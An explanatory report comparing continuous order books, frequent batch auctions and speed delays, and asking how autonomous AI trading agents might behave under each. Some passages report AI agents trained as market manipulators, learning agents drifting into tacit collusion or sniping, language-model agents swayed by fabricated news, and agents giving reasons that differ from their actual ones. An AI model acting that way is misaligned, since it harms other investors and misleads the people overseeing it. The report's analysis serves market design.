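# Designing exchange rules for markets populated by autonomous AI trading agents

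## How exchanges match orders and which AI agents trade on them

An exchange is a marketplace where people and firms buy and sell shares, bonds, futures and other assets under common rules that determine who trades, at what price and in what order. Brokers once shouted orders across a trading floor, but computer programs now send most orders on large stock exchanges. Since 2026, some retail brokers have let customers delegate trading decisions to AI agents, which are programs that choose their own orders to pursue a goal.

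Market rules matter a great deal even when traders are simple. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes earlier laboratory markets in which programs that bid at random, barred only from loss-making trades, were nearly as efficient as human traders. Learning agents are harder to design for because they adapt to whatever the rules reward, including behavior the designer didn't mean to reward.

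### One order book, two ways to clear it

Most stock exchanges use a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Here is a small one for a single share.

| Side | Trader | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | Dan | 200 | $10.03 |
| Sell | Cara (arrived second) | 300 | $10.02 |
| Sell | Ben (arrived first) | 100 | $10.02 |
| Buy | Eve | 200 | $10.00 |
| Buy | Farid | 300 | $9.99 |

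The spread is the gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, here two cents. Anyone who wants to trade at once must buy at $10.02 or sell at $10.00. Both prices are one cent worse than the midpoint of $10.01, so trading immediately costs half the spread. The tick size is the smallest price step the exchange allows. Here it is one cent, so a seller who wants to trade ahead of Ben has to offer a full cent less. If the tick were tiny, a rival could get ahead of him for almost nothing, so arriving early is more valuable when the tick is large.

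Gita sends an order to buy 500 shares at up to $10.03. Under continuous trading, the exchange processes it the moment it arrives, taking the best price first and, at equal prices, the earliest arrival first. Gita buys 100 shares from Ben and 300 from Cara at $10.02, then 100 from Dan at $10.03, and pays $5,011. Had Gita wanted only 150 shares, Ben would have sold 100 and Cara 50, because Ben came first. Gita's average price is $10.022. The extra fifth of a cent beyond the half-spread is price impact, the amount by which an order moves the price against its sender. A moment later, Hugo offers to sell 200 shares at $10.00 or better. Eve has the best standing bid, so Hugo gets $10.00 a share, or $2,000.

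A frequent batch auction treats the same seven orders differently. The exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short fixed interval, adds up how much traders would buy and sell at each price, and executes all the resulting trades at one price.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 700 | 200 | 200 |
| $10.01 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| $10.02 | 500 | 600 | 500 |
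| $10.03 | 500 | 800 | 500 |

Supply meets demand at $10.02, where 500 shares trade and 100 shares on offer go unsold. The same 500 shares could trade at $10.03, but 300 would go unsold. Gita buys 500 shares at $10.02 and Hugo sells 200. Ben and Cara supply the other 300 out of the 400 they offered. The exchange divides these in proportion to the size of their offers, without giving Ben priority for arriving early, so Ben sells 75 and Cara sells 225.

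Gita pays $1 less than under continuous trading, and Hugo receives $4 more. The $5 comes from the five traders with standing offers, who together sell a net 300 shares under either rule but collect $3,006 instead of $3,011. Gita and Hugo in effect trade with each other, whereas under continuous trading each gave up money to traders whose offers were already waiting.

This calculation holds the orders fixed, but traders who face a new rule send different orders. It also leaves out the effect of delay. Aldridge stresses that no trade can occur between one clearing and the next, so no price can form. The calculation therefore doesn't show that batching is cheaper. Many exchanges already use batching to open and close the day, through a single-price auction, and Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions for ordinary trading until 2020.

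### What market makers fear, and the Kyle market

Ben, Cara and the others may be market makers, traders who earn the spread by standing ready to buy and sell. Their main risk is adverse selection, the loss from trading with someone who knows more or reacts sooner.

This hazard alone creates a spread. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $10.10 or $9.90, and one trader in ten knows which. The other nine buy or sell at random. When a buy order arrives, the chance that the share is worth $10.10 rises from 50% to 55%, because informed traders buy only in that case. A market maker who wants to break even must therefore sell at $10.01 and, by the same reasoning, buy at $9.99. If two traders in ten knew the value, the spread would double. A trader with no private information can inflict the same kind of loss by sniping, which means reacting to public news before Ben can cancel an outdated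 offer.

Many of the studies of learning agents in financial markets use a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. It has no order book at all. An informed trader knows the asset's true value *v* and sends an order for *x* shares. Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to value (to pay a bill, say), send a combined order *u*. The market maker sees only the total, *x* + *u*, and cannot tell the two parts apart. A large total suggests good news, so the market maker raises the price in proportion:

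*p* = *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*)

Here *p*₀ is the price before trading and λ is the price impact of one share. The informed trader expects to earn *x*(*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*), which is greatest at *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/2λ. Competition makes the market maker set the price equal to the best estimate of value given the total order. When value and noise both follow bell curves, these conditions give λ = σᵥ/2σᵤ, where σᵥ is the typical size of a surprise in value and σᵤ is the typical size of the noise order. More noise makes the informed trader's order harder to detect and lowers the price impact.

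If the price starts at $10.00, surprises are typically ten cents, and noise orders typically total 1,000 shares, then λ is $0.00005, so every 100 shares move the price by half a cent. A trader who knows the share is worth $10.10 does best by ordering 1,000 shares, which on average raises the price to $10.05 and earns $50. Ordering 2,000 shares would on average raise the price to $10.10 and earn nothing.

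### Four kinds of automated trader

The oldest kind of trading agent follows fixed rules written by a programmer, such as sending one-fiftieth of the order every minute or canceling the offer if the related future moves by a tick. The program can be fast and elaborate, but it changes only when someone rewrites it.

Agents that learn by trial and reward have no such script. The simplest method, and the workhorse of research on algorithmic collusion, is Q-learning. Picture an informed agent in the Kyle market with a table. Each row is a situation, such as how good the news is. Each column is an order size. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and in later rounds, from sending that order in that situation. In every round the agent finds the row for its situation and usually picks the order with the highest estimate. Now and then it picks at random, since otherwise it would never learn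 what the other orders earn. The market clears, the agent records its profit and the next situation, and it corrects the one cell it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose the old estimate is $400, α is 0.1, δ is 0.95, the round earns $30 and the best estimate in the next row is $420. The term in brackets is $30 + $399 = $429, so the cell rises from $400 to $402.90. The table usually settles if the algorithm repeats this update many thousands of times while making random picks less and less often.

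The Q-learning procedure has no built-in model of rivals or the market. Mathematicians have proved that it finds the best course of action if it explores enough, its learning rate shrinks suitably, and the odds it faces stay fixed. Other learners break the last condition, because each agent's odds change as the others adjust. So there is no general theorem for where several Q-learners trading together will end up, and researchers have to run them to find out. If the rows of its table record what rivals did last time, an agent can learn to respond to their behaviour, but without that record it has no way to punish them.

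A table is impractical when the situation includes a whole order book, because there are more possible states than any agent could visit. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that generalises from situations it has met to similar ones. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained agents with two standard versions of this method. A Deep Q-Network estimates the value of each action, much as the table does, while REINFORCE directly raises the probability of actions that earned more than expected. The agents shared an environment but had different reward functions, which made them an arbitrageur, a manipulator and a herd-follower. Herd-followers produced the most frequent but shortest episodes of market stress, and manipulators produced the fewest but most persistent. The owner's choice of reward can thus matter as much as the learning method, and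 an exchange does not see that choice.

Language-model agents use a large language model to read market information as text and choose their orders. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, describes early systems built on one model with a layered memory, and later ones organized like a trading firm, in which agents in analyst, trader and risk roles debate before acting. Some developers now tune the models with reinforcement learning on trading profits, so these agents are becoming harder to distinguish from the previous kind.

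These agents differ from conventional algorithms in ways that matter to market supervisors. Nobody has written down the logic behind their orders, and the reasons an agent gives may not be the reasons it acted. They carry beliefs from one session to the next. They may respond differently to identical inputs, and the vendor may update the underlying model without the trading firm changing anything. They are also easy to manipulate through text. In one test that Ren and colleagues review, 26.7% of fabricated news items changed the agent's trade. Strong backtest results can be misleading because the model may remember what happened in the test period from its training data. Another study in their survey found that the agents' Sharpe ratios (return per unit of risk) fell by 51 to 62% when they were tested on data from after the model's training cutoff.

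### How much of this is live

Conventional algorithms dominate trading. Aldridge writes that high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s. Cocksedge reports in *Beyond the Data* that about 63% of hedge funds in a 2025 survey relied on algorithms for more than half of their trading. Speed still matters to many of these firms. In a survey reported in Finance Magnates' *One in five quant firms lacks backup market data as volatility surges*, about 62% of quantitative trading firms said they had to stay competitive on latency, the delay in receiving data and sending orders, and 24% said they had to be at the front.

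Learning agents are much harder to count, because firms guard their methods. The European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, surveyed 728 firms in the third quarter of 2025. Its report *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) lists 836 uses of AI, running or in development, including ten in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. About 17% of the 836 uses involved language-model agents with access to outside tools, and only a tenth of those were highly autonomous.

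The sample probably misses much of the relevant trading, since nearly two-thirds of the respondents had fewer than 50 staff and only eight were in the Netherlands, home to several of Europe's largest proprietary trading firms. ESMA's categories also do not separate reinforcement learning from other methods, so the figures do not show how many live traders resemble the Q-learners studied in research. One confirmed use of reinforcement learning is by an exchange itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type based on it, according to the industry site LiquidityFinder.

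Language-model agents are easier to see because retail brokers advertise them. On May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026), a US broker, announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to a separate account, where the agents can place stock orders without approval for each one. Robinhood later added options and crypto. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* names Webull, Public.com and eToro among the platforms with related services. By early July, Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts. The Information, a technology news site, found that these customers were mostly experimenting, some by pitting one agent against another and some by using the agent for research without trading. In late October, the accounts held over $250 million, about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, according to 金融界's report on Robinhood's earnings call, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*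 (2026). Robinhood's chief executive said use was accelerating.

Even this small flow raises the problem of adverse selection. Trading firms pay Robinhood for its customers' orders because those orders rarely signal where the price is going. The Information points out that agents' orders could be worth less to a market maker if agents react to news faster than people do, but could be worth more if their strategies are easy to predict. In July, the feature was too new for anyone to know whether the orders were worth more or less.

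Reports from large institutions conflict. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, describes major US banks giving agents real jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise skepticism because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no agreed way to measure the return on it. In the most recent report, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), published on Risk.net on November 20, traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their view fits the numbers above better than the banks' promotion does. Autonomous agents trade real money in late 2026, but there is no sign yet that they make up a large part of any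 major exchange's volume, although proprietary firms don't disclose their trading. This is why so much of the evidence on exchange rules for agents comes from simulations.

### What the rules can change

Exchange rules affect three kinds of behaviour. One is order splitting, which means dividing a large order into small pieces over time. Traders in the Kyle market have a reason to do this, because a large order moves the price and reveals more of what they know than a small one does.

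Price-time priority encourages racing because a trader gains by arriving before others, and firms spend heavily to do so. If a new rule makes speed worthless, firms may compete on strategy instead, such as by predicting what the other agents will do.

The last is tacit collusion, in which traders keep profits above the competitive level without communicating, through the threat of punishing anyone who deviates. If a second informed trader joins the Kyle example and the market maker's rule stays the same, each trader buys about 667 shares at the Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing course alone, and together they earn about $44. If each bought only 500, they would share $50, but either could then earn more by buying 750 while the other still bought 500. The pair can sustain the higher profit only if something deters this, and whether learning agents discover a deterrent by themselves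 is among the most contested questions in the field.

The main views on design differ over which of these behaviours does the most harm. Defenders of continuous trading hold that the benefits of constantly available prices, and of competition among market makers to supply them, outweigh the harm of the speed race. Advocates of frequent batch auctions think the race is pure waste and would end it by treating orders that arrive within the same short interval as simultaneous. A third camp notes that large investors already split their orders, and would have the exchange do this for them by accepting orders to buy or sell gradually at a chosen rate. Others regard tacit collusion among learning agents as the main danger and would judge any rule by how easily agents can sustain profits above the competitive level under it. Sceptics reply that such profits often arise because agents have learned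 badly, without any threat of punishment to sustain them, in which case rules designed to break up collusion would address the wrong problem.

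## The case for keeping continuous trading

Defenders of continuous trading first point out that investors can trade at any moment of the day. A fund that hears bad news, or a bank that needs to hedge an option it has just sold, can trade within milliseconds at a price already on the screen. Each trade also gives everyone else a new price to act on. In a batch auction, the fund and the bank must wait for the next clearing, and until then neither knows the price or how much of its order will trade.

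Citadel Securities argues in *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) that continuous trading brings higher volume, narrower spreads, steadier prices and better price discovery, and that these benefits make it cheaper for companies to raise capital. The firm repeated the argument in the World Federation of Exchanges' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?*. Citadel Securities is a large market maker and exchanges earn fees on volume, so evidence from people without a financial stake should count for more.

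In the best-known early study, published in 2011, Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used a staggered change at the New York Stock Exchange to isolate the effect of algorithmic trading. Clerks there updated displayed quotes by hand until 2003, when the exchange began automating the job for one group of stocks after another. This made algorithms more useful in the stocks that had switched. The researchers found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, mainly in large stocks, and made quotes more informative.

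In 2014, Jonathan Brogaard, Terrence Hendershott and Ryan Riordan published a study of 120 stocks on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009, using data that identified the trades of 26 high-frequency firms. These firms traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, which moved prices closer to value. They did this with orders that hit other traders' quotes, so the trades that corrected prices also cost those traders money. The firms' own standing quotes suffered adverse selection too.

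The evidence on trading speed within continuous markets is similarly mixed. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) collects estimates of changes in the effective spread, which is twice the gap between the price a trader gets and the midpoint. The spread fell by 2.0% when market makers in Sweden got faster connections and by 10% after an upgrade in Japan. But it also fell by 2.6% in the United States when rain disrupted some fast traders' strategies. Investors seem to benefit both when market makers get faster and when snipers get slower.

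None of these studies compares continuous trading with batching. They show that automated quoting works better than quoting by clerks, but an exchange that runs batch auctions can also have automated market makers. The data in the 2011 and 2014 studies also predate the 2010 Flash Crash, in which fast traders amplified a sudden fall in prices.

### How often a market should clear

*What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?* (Du and Zhu, 2016) shows why a market should not always clear as often as it can, even when traders lose by waiting. In the paper's model, *n* traders hold an asset, and each finds it increasingly costly to hold too much or too little. News changes what the asset is worth and how much of it each trader wants. The market holds a single-price auction at regular intervals, in which every trader states how much to buy or sell at each price.

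Traders split their orders across auctions to limit their price impact. If the next auction is only a second away, they lose little by waiting, so they trade less in each one. Du and Zhu prove that the extra auctions don't make up for the smaller orders. Until new information arrives, more frequent auctions therefore slow the asset's movement to the traders who value it most.

The share of the misallocation cost that remains because of this caution is

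*L* = *q* / (*nα* − 1)

Here *q* is the fraction of each trader's gap that is left after an auction, and *α*, which lies between 0 and 1, is lower when adverse selection is worse. *q* rises from 1/(*nα* − 1) when auctions are very rare to 1 when they are almost continuous. With ten traders and no adverse selection, *L* therefore rises from about 1% to 11% as auctions become more frequent. With 1,000 traders it never exceeds about 0.1%, so speed does little harm in a market with many traders.

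However, infrequent auctions can make traders react late to news. How much this matters depends on whether they know when the news is coming. Suppose it arrives every hour on the hour. Auctions on the hour let everyone respond immediately. Another auction at half past would give traders nothing new to respond to, but expecting it would make them trade less on the hour. If traders start out alike, the best auction frequency is the same as the frequency of the news.

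Now let the same news arrive at random. Hourly auctions would make it wait half an hour on average, so it pays to clear much more often. If *μ* is the average number of news arrivals per day, the best number of auctions per day is at least

(*nα*/2 − 1/3) × *μ*

Du and Zhu applied this formula to four futures contracts and 146 US stocks. The median stock had about 2,731 traders and 669 price changes a day, or a price change every 35 seconds. If each price change counts as news and *α* is 0.9, the formula gives about 822,000 auctions per trading day, or 35 a second. Their other estimates vary widely, partly because they tried two measures of news.

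| Asset | Best auctions per second, counting price changes as news | Counting market-wide news articles |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 futures | 1,944 | 9.7 |
| Apple | 8,693 | 34 |
| Median stock | 35 | 8.5 |
| Stock at the 10th percentile | 0.02 (one every 45 seconds) | 0.3 (one every 3 seconds) |

For the futures contract, the two measures differ by a factor of 200. Du and Zhu's figure for the number of traders in each stock is also a rough guess. For most stocks, they multiplied the number of brokers by 50 and capped the result at twice the number of trades. They ask readers to trust only the orders of magnitude, and they advise that any slowdown start with small stocks. Fricke and Gerig (2015), in *Too Fast or Too Slow?*, also find that the best frequency varies by asset. In their model, it depends on volatility, trading intensity and correlation with other securities.

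The random-news result is better evidence for fast clearing than for the continuous order book, although Aldridge's survey cites it as evidence of batching's drawbacks. Every market in Du and Zhu's model is a sequence of single-price auctions, and they note that even their "continuous" limit is not a limit order book. The model also leaves out spending on speed. An exchange that cleared S&P futures ten times a second would match their lower estimate while still running frequent batch auctions.

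It is also unclear whether learning agents would behave like these traders, who hold back because they foresee the next auction. A Q-learning agent would hold back only if it put enough weight on future profit and had explored enough to learn that holding back is more profitable.

### Hidden books and the price of waiting

*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) defends continuous matching more directly, treating trading venues as queues. A buyer who values a share at *V* and pays *p* gains *V* − *p*, less a fixed trading cost and a personal cost for each unit of waiting time. Traders can pay the spread and trade at once, post an offer and wait, or stay out of the market. The model compares an open order book, a batch auction and a dark pool, which matches orders continuously but hides standing orders.

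The open book beats the batch auction because an auction makes everyone wait half an interval on average, even people in a hurry. Orders in an auction may also go unfilled when one side has too many, and that risk keeps some traders away. The dark pool does better than the open book because it hides the queue. Traders who can see the queue hold back or rush to improve their place in it, which wastes time without creating any gains from trade. Prices don't affect the comparison because whatever a buyer overpays goes to the seller.

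In a simulation with 20,000 traders, total welfare was 52% higher in the open book than in the batch auction, and 17% higher in the dark pool than in the open book. When traders arrived at less than about half the baseline rate, welfare was higher in the batch auction than in the open book, because pooling orders helps buyers and sellers find each other in a thin market.

The 52% figure depends on a very high cost of waiting. In the baseline, the share is worth 100 and the average trader loses 0.5 per unit of time, which Aldridge equates with one second. The average wait in a one-second auction is half a second, which costs the average trader 0.25, or 25 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the share's value. In Brogaard and colleagues' data, which Du and Zhu cite, the whole spread on a large US stock was 4.7 basis points. Few investors would pay five times the spread to save half a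 second. When Aldridge shortened the interval to a tenth of a second, the batch auction did slightly better than the open book.

The model also omits speed races, as Aldridge acknowledges, so it leaves out the main benefit that advocates claim for batching. Traders in the model all agree on the asset's underlying value, so there is no public news for a sniper to exploit. The dark pool's advantage depends on reference prices from a liquid open market, so a whole market can't be designed that way. Aldridge's survey lists the author's affiliation as a company, AbleBlox, which may have a commercial interest in one of these designs. The ranking is useful mainly for identifying forced waiting and visible queues as drawbacks, and it gives little reason to reject auctions that clear several times a second.

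### What happened when Taiwan switched

Taiwan is the closest thing to a direct test. It was the only major stock market that ran auctions all day, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. Between 2010 and 2014, its exchange cut the interval between auctions in four steps, from 25 seconds to five. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market improved overall, although Aldridge describes the effects on pricing efficiency as mixed. This is evidence that 25 seconds was too long, but it doesn't show whether five seconds was also too long.

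Taiwan's stock exchange moved to continuous trading on March 23, 2020, during the pandemic sell-off. The Taiwanese index fell 3.7% that day, so a simple before-and-after comparison would confuse the effects of the pandemic with those of the new trading rules. Indriawan and colleagues therefore paired each of the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with a similar one in South Korea, which had a comparable outbreak and response. They compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, leaving out the worst of the panic.

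Adverse selection in Taiwan rose from 4.66 to 8.43 basis points. The rest of the effective spread, which covers market makers' other costs and their profit, fell from 17.73 to 15.07. Market makers may have found it easier to manage their holdings when they could trade at any time, or they may have faced more competition; the data cannot separate these explanations. Relative to the Korean stocks, adverse selection increased by 36.4%, the effective spread by 5.1% and volume by 5.8%. Only one of four measures of price efficiency improved, and the other three showed no clear change.

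The harm was concentrated in heavily traded stocks. Adverse selection rose by 39% in the most traded third of the sample. It rose by 33% in the least traded third, but a fall in other costs offset the increase there. Indriawan and colleagues think sniping produced much of the extra volume. If so, an exchange that earns fees on volume can profit from a rule that makes trading more expensive for its customers.

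These results contradict Citadel Securities, which compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and reported narrower spreads and more stable prices. The Korean comparison deserves more weight for large companies because it matches individual stocks and its result holds when the panic months are included.

Yi-Tsung Lee, Roberto Riccò and Kai Wang found that after the change to continuous trading, prices became significantly more efficient for small and mid-sized companies but only marginally more efficient for large ones. Shares in the small and mid-sized companies also earned unusually high returns around the change. Chicago Booth Review's *A Market without HFT?* (2023) reports that fast investors made more money in the smaller stocks and individuals lost more, but that Lee and colleagues still judged continuous trading the better system.

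The two studies are compatible, because Indriawan and colleagues looked only at the 100 largest companies. The evidence is harder to reconcile with theory, since Du and Zhu's model and Aldridge's both imply that thinly traded stocks benefit most from batching, yet in Taiwan these were the stocks whose prices improved without it. This may be because the models measure whether assets reach the people who value them most, while Lee and colleagues measured how well prices reflect information. The switch also changed more than the matching rule. According to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024), the exchange introduced market orders and two other order types at the same time and kept auctions at the open and close.

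Taiwan's experience is also weak evidence about batch intervals much shorter than five seconds. *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* (Jagannathan, 2022) matched a sequence of orders from a continuous market in one-second batches and found nearly the same trades and prices. That weakens the claim that batching must harm price discovery, though the exercise can't show how traders would have changed their orders under batching.

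### Where Europe's auctions get their prices

Several European exchanges run periodic auctions next to continuous order books. ESMA reviewed these auctions in 2019, and its findings, as Aldridge reports them, weaken the claim that Europe proves batching works. Traders had pegged 99.9% of the orders to reference prices from elsewhere, so the order prices moved automatically with those references. About 80% of orders traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. ESMA proposed that auctions which trade only at the midpoint should not count as forming prices.

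Defenders of continuous trading can fairly conclude that these European auctions rely on the continuous market they are supposed to replace, but not that every auction must rely on one. Taiwan's exchange set prices by auction all day for years without a continuous order book of its own to copy. Traders in Europe's auctions use prices from the continuous market because good ones are available there.

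European evidence on trading costs is also mixed. Rules that restricted dark trading in 2018 pushed more trading into batch auctions. In research described by Chicago Booth Review, Zeyu Zhang and Gbenga Ibikunle link those restrictions to worse liquidity and less informative prices, but they link the growth of batch auctions to lower adverse selection for slower traders.

### Delays as a repair

Some people who accept that sniping is a problem would keep the continuous book but slow access to it. Suppose Ben is offering shares at $10.02 when the price of a related future jumps, making the shares worth $10.05. Ben sends a cancellation and a sniper sends an order to buy. If the exchange processes the sniper's order first, the sniper gains three cents a share at Ben's expense.

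The US exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. This doesn't protect Ben, because his cancellation and the sniper's order are delayed equally and arrive in the same sequence. It does protect Eve, who has pegged her order to the midpoint of prices across all exchanges. IEX reads those prices and updates her order without the delay, so her price has already changed when the sniper's order arrives. The equal delay protects investors who let the exchange set their price, but leaves ordinary displayed quotes exposed to snipers. IEX later addressed this by adding a displayed order that moves automatically when a formula predicts a price change. NYSE American copied the delay in 2017 and abandoned it in 2019.

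Markus Baldauf and Joshua Mollner analysed a different rule in 2020, under which the exchange delays every message except cancellations. Ben's cancellation takes effect at once while the sniper's order waits, so Ben avoids the trade if he reacts within the delay. Because he loses less to snipers, competition leads him to quote a narrower spread.

Investors who trade on their own research bear part of the cost. When one of them buys on several exchanges at once, market makers can see the first purchase and withdraw their offers on the other exchanges before the remaining orders arrive. The investor earns less from the research and has less reason to do it, so prices may become less informative. Baldauf and Mollner find that the ordinary continuous book is inefficient even with this trade-off, because another design could improve either spreads or the information in prices without worsening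 the other. Frequent batch auctions and their delay both remove this inefficiency.

A Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, tried something similar in 2015. It delayed most incoming orders by a random one to three milliseconds and exempted certain large quotes. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf found that market makers on Alpha used the time to watch trades elsewhere and withdraw their quotes, and that trading costs rose on other exchanges. Bank of Canada researchers studied the same redesign and found no effect on trading costs across the market. Alpha had also changed its fees, so the delay's effect is hard to isolate.

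Laboratory evidence supports the distinction between the two kinds of delay. Mariana Khapko and Marius Zoican let participants in an experimental market pay for faster technology. A delay that favoured market makers reduced this spending by about 20%, so most of the spending remained, while a delay applied equally to all traders made no difference.

Both repairs suit machines that react in microseconds. A language-model agent that takes a second to read a headline couldn't cancel a quote within three milliseconds, so exempting cancellations from the delay wouldn't help it. It could still use a pegged order, because the exchange would quickly reprice the order for it.

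## The case for frequent batch auctions

Advocates of frequent batch auctions think delays do not fix the underlying fault. A continuous exchange handles messages one at a time, so one always comes first, even when every firm sees the same news at the same moment and reacts equally fast. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in a 2015 paper that this alone makes trading more expensive and sets off a wasteful race for speed. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, restates the model behind the argument.

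### A spread with no private information

The model excludes the usual reasons for a spread. Nobody has private information or minds holding the share, and everyone can see what it is worth. Investors arrive at random, each wanting to buy or sell one share immediately, and *N* equally fast trading firms compete to trade with them. Public news occasionally changes the share's value. One would expect competition to reduce the spread to zero.

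Suppose the share is worth $10.01, and Ben offers to sell one at $10.02 and to buy one at $10.00. His half-spread, *h*, is one cent. News then raises the value to $10.04. Ben's cancellation and the other firms' orders to buy at $10.02 reach the exchange together, *N* messages in all. The exchange processes Ben's first one time in *N*. Otherwise, he sells a share worth $10.04 for $10.02.

Ben has to recover this loss from investors. Let *I* be the number of investors who arrive per day, *μ* the number of news events per day and *J* the size of the price jump. A sniper gains *J* − *h* if the jump is larger than the half-spread, and otherwise leaves the quote alone. If *E* is the average of this gain over all news events, counting small jumps as zero, the expected daily profits are:

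Ben: *I* × *h* − *μ* × *E* × (*N* − 1)/*N*

Each sniper: *μ* × *E* × 1/*N*

If Ben earned more than the snipers, one of them would quote a narrower spread and take his place. If he earned less, he would stop quoting and become a sniper. The two profits must therefore be equal, and *N* cancels out:

*I* × *h* = *μ* × *E*

The left side is what investors pay in a day, and the right side is what the races are worth.

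Suppose every jump is 3 cents and investors arrive twice as often as news. The equation becomes 2*h* = 3 − *h*, so *h* is 1 cent. Investors pay a two-cent spread even though the news is public and every firm sees it at once.

Between one news event and the next, two investors pay Ben a cent each. With five firms in the race, the news then costs him 2 cents four times out of five, or 1.6 cents on average, which leaves him 0.4 cents. Each of the four snipers wins one race in five, worth 2 cents, and so also averages 0.4 cents.

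### Why every firm buys speed and none gains

Suppose a faster connection costs 0.4 cents over the same period. If only one sniper bought it, that firm would win every race and collect 2 cents each time, so every firm has a reason to buy. Once all five have bought it, each again wins one race in five, and the connection costs as much as the 0.4 cents each firm wins on average. They would all be better off if nobody had bought it, but a firm that went without it would lose every race to the others. Investors still pay 2 cents per news event, and all of it now goes to cables, hardware and engineers.

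The equation for *h* does not include speed. Making every firm a thousand times faster would neither narrow the spread nor shrink the prize, so the race has no natural end. In 2010, Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish notes that faster links soon made it obsolete.

A firm that is too slow to race can still quote, but in the example it only breaks even, because each news event costs it the full 2 cents, which is what it collects from two investors. An AI agent that takes a second to read the news would also only break even on a continuous exchange, before paying for its computing. A fast agent that learns would have a strong incentive to start sniping. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) argues more generally that adaptive agents may learn which behaviours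 a market rewards, and lists latency races among the likely results.

Budish, Cramton and Shim's own evidence came from two products that track the S&P 500 index, a future traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Their prices move almost perfectly together over a minute, but the correlation breaks down over a fraction of a second. In one episode from August 2011, described in Marner-Hausen's *Developing a Framework for Real-Time Trading in a Laboratory Financial Market* (2022), the future jumped and the fund took about 30 milliseconds to follow. Anyone who saw the jump early enough could buy the fund at the old price. The 2015 paper valued this kind of trade between the two products at about $75 million a year and found that the profits didn't shrink between 2005 and 2011 as firms became faster, which is what the equation implies.

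### How a batch auction shrinks the prize

Suppose the exchange instead clears all orders together every tenth of a second, and the fastest sniper can react 100 microseconds sooner than Ben. That head start is useless for almost all news, because Ben's cancellation still reaches the exchange before the next clearing, leaving the sniper no outdated offer to hit. The sniper gains only if the news comes so late in the interval that the sniper's order arrives before the clearing but Ben's cancellation doesn't. That window lasts 100 microseconds, a thousandth of the interval.

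Even then, the sniper may have to pay a fair price. Suppose Ben's offer at $10.02 is stuck in the auction, the share is now worth $10.04, and two fast firms want it. The higher bid wins regardless of which arrived first, so both firms bid $10.04. The auction clears at that price and Ben loses nothing. In the model, if all firms are equally fast, the spread falls to zero and nobody pays for speed.

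The chance to cancel is worth little to an AI agent that needs a full second to react, because its old quote would stay exposed through about ten auctions. Such an agent would depend on the other protection, the snipers bidding against each other. Two snipers are enough to push the price to $10.04, but a single sniper could still buy the share at $10.02. Batching at this speed would therefore protect slow agents only in markets where several fast firms compete for the same trades.

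### Counting races on the London Stock Exchange

The extent of sniping across a whole market can't be measured from one pair of index products, and a spokesman for high-frequency traders once called widespread latency arbitrage a myth. Ordinary market data record only the winner of a race, not the snipers who arrive too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) therefore used the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, which includes the replies telling firms that an order or a cancellation has failed. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to get these records, which covered about 2.2 billion messages about FTSE 350 shares over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

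Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when four things were true:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- At least one of them was trying to trade, while the others were trying either to trade or to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived so close together that the second sender couldn't have been reacting to the first.

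Applying the last condition required measuring how soon a firm could respond to the first message. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 microseconds to respond. A message that arrived within that combined time of the first had to be a response to something else. Aquilina and colleagues calculated this limit separately for each race and capped it at 500 microseconds.

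The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average, and most often by 5 to 10. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. The races in a typical large share lasted a total of 43 thousandths of a second per day but accounted for 22% of trading volume.

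Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the buying and selling against standing quotes in races but supplied only 42% of those quotes. So much of the money went from slower firms to the fastest ones, much as it does from the slow market maker in the model. Attempts to trade outnumbered attempts to cancel by more than seven to one. In at least three-quarters of races, two or more orders to trade arrived within 500 microseconds, which suggests that snipers in a batch auction would usually have to outbid each other.

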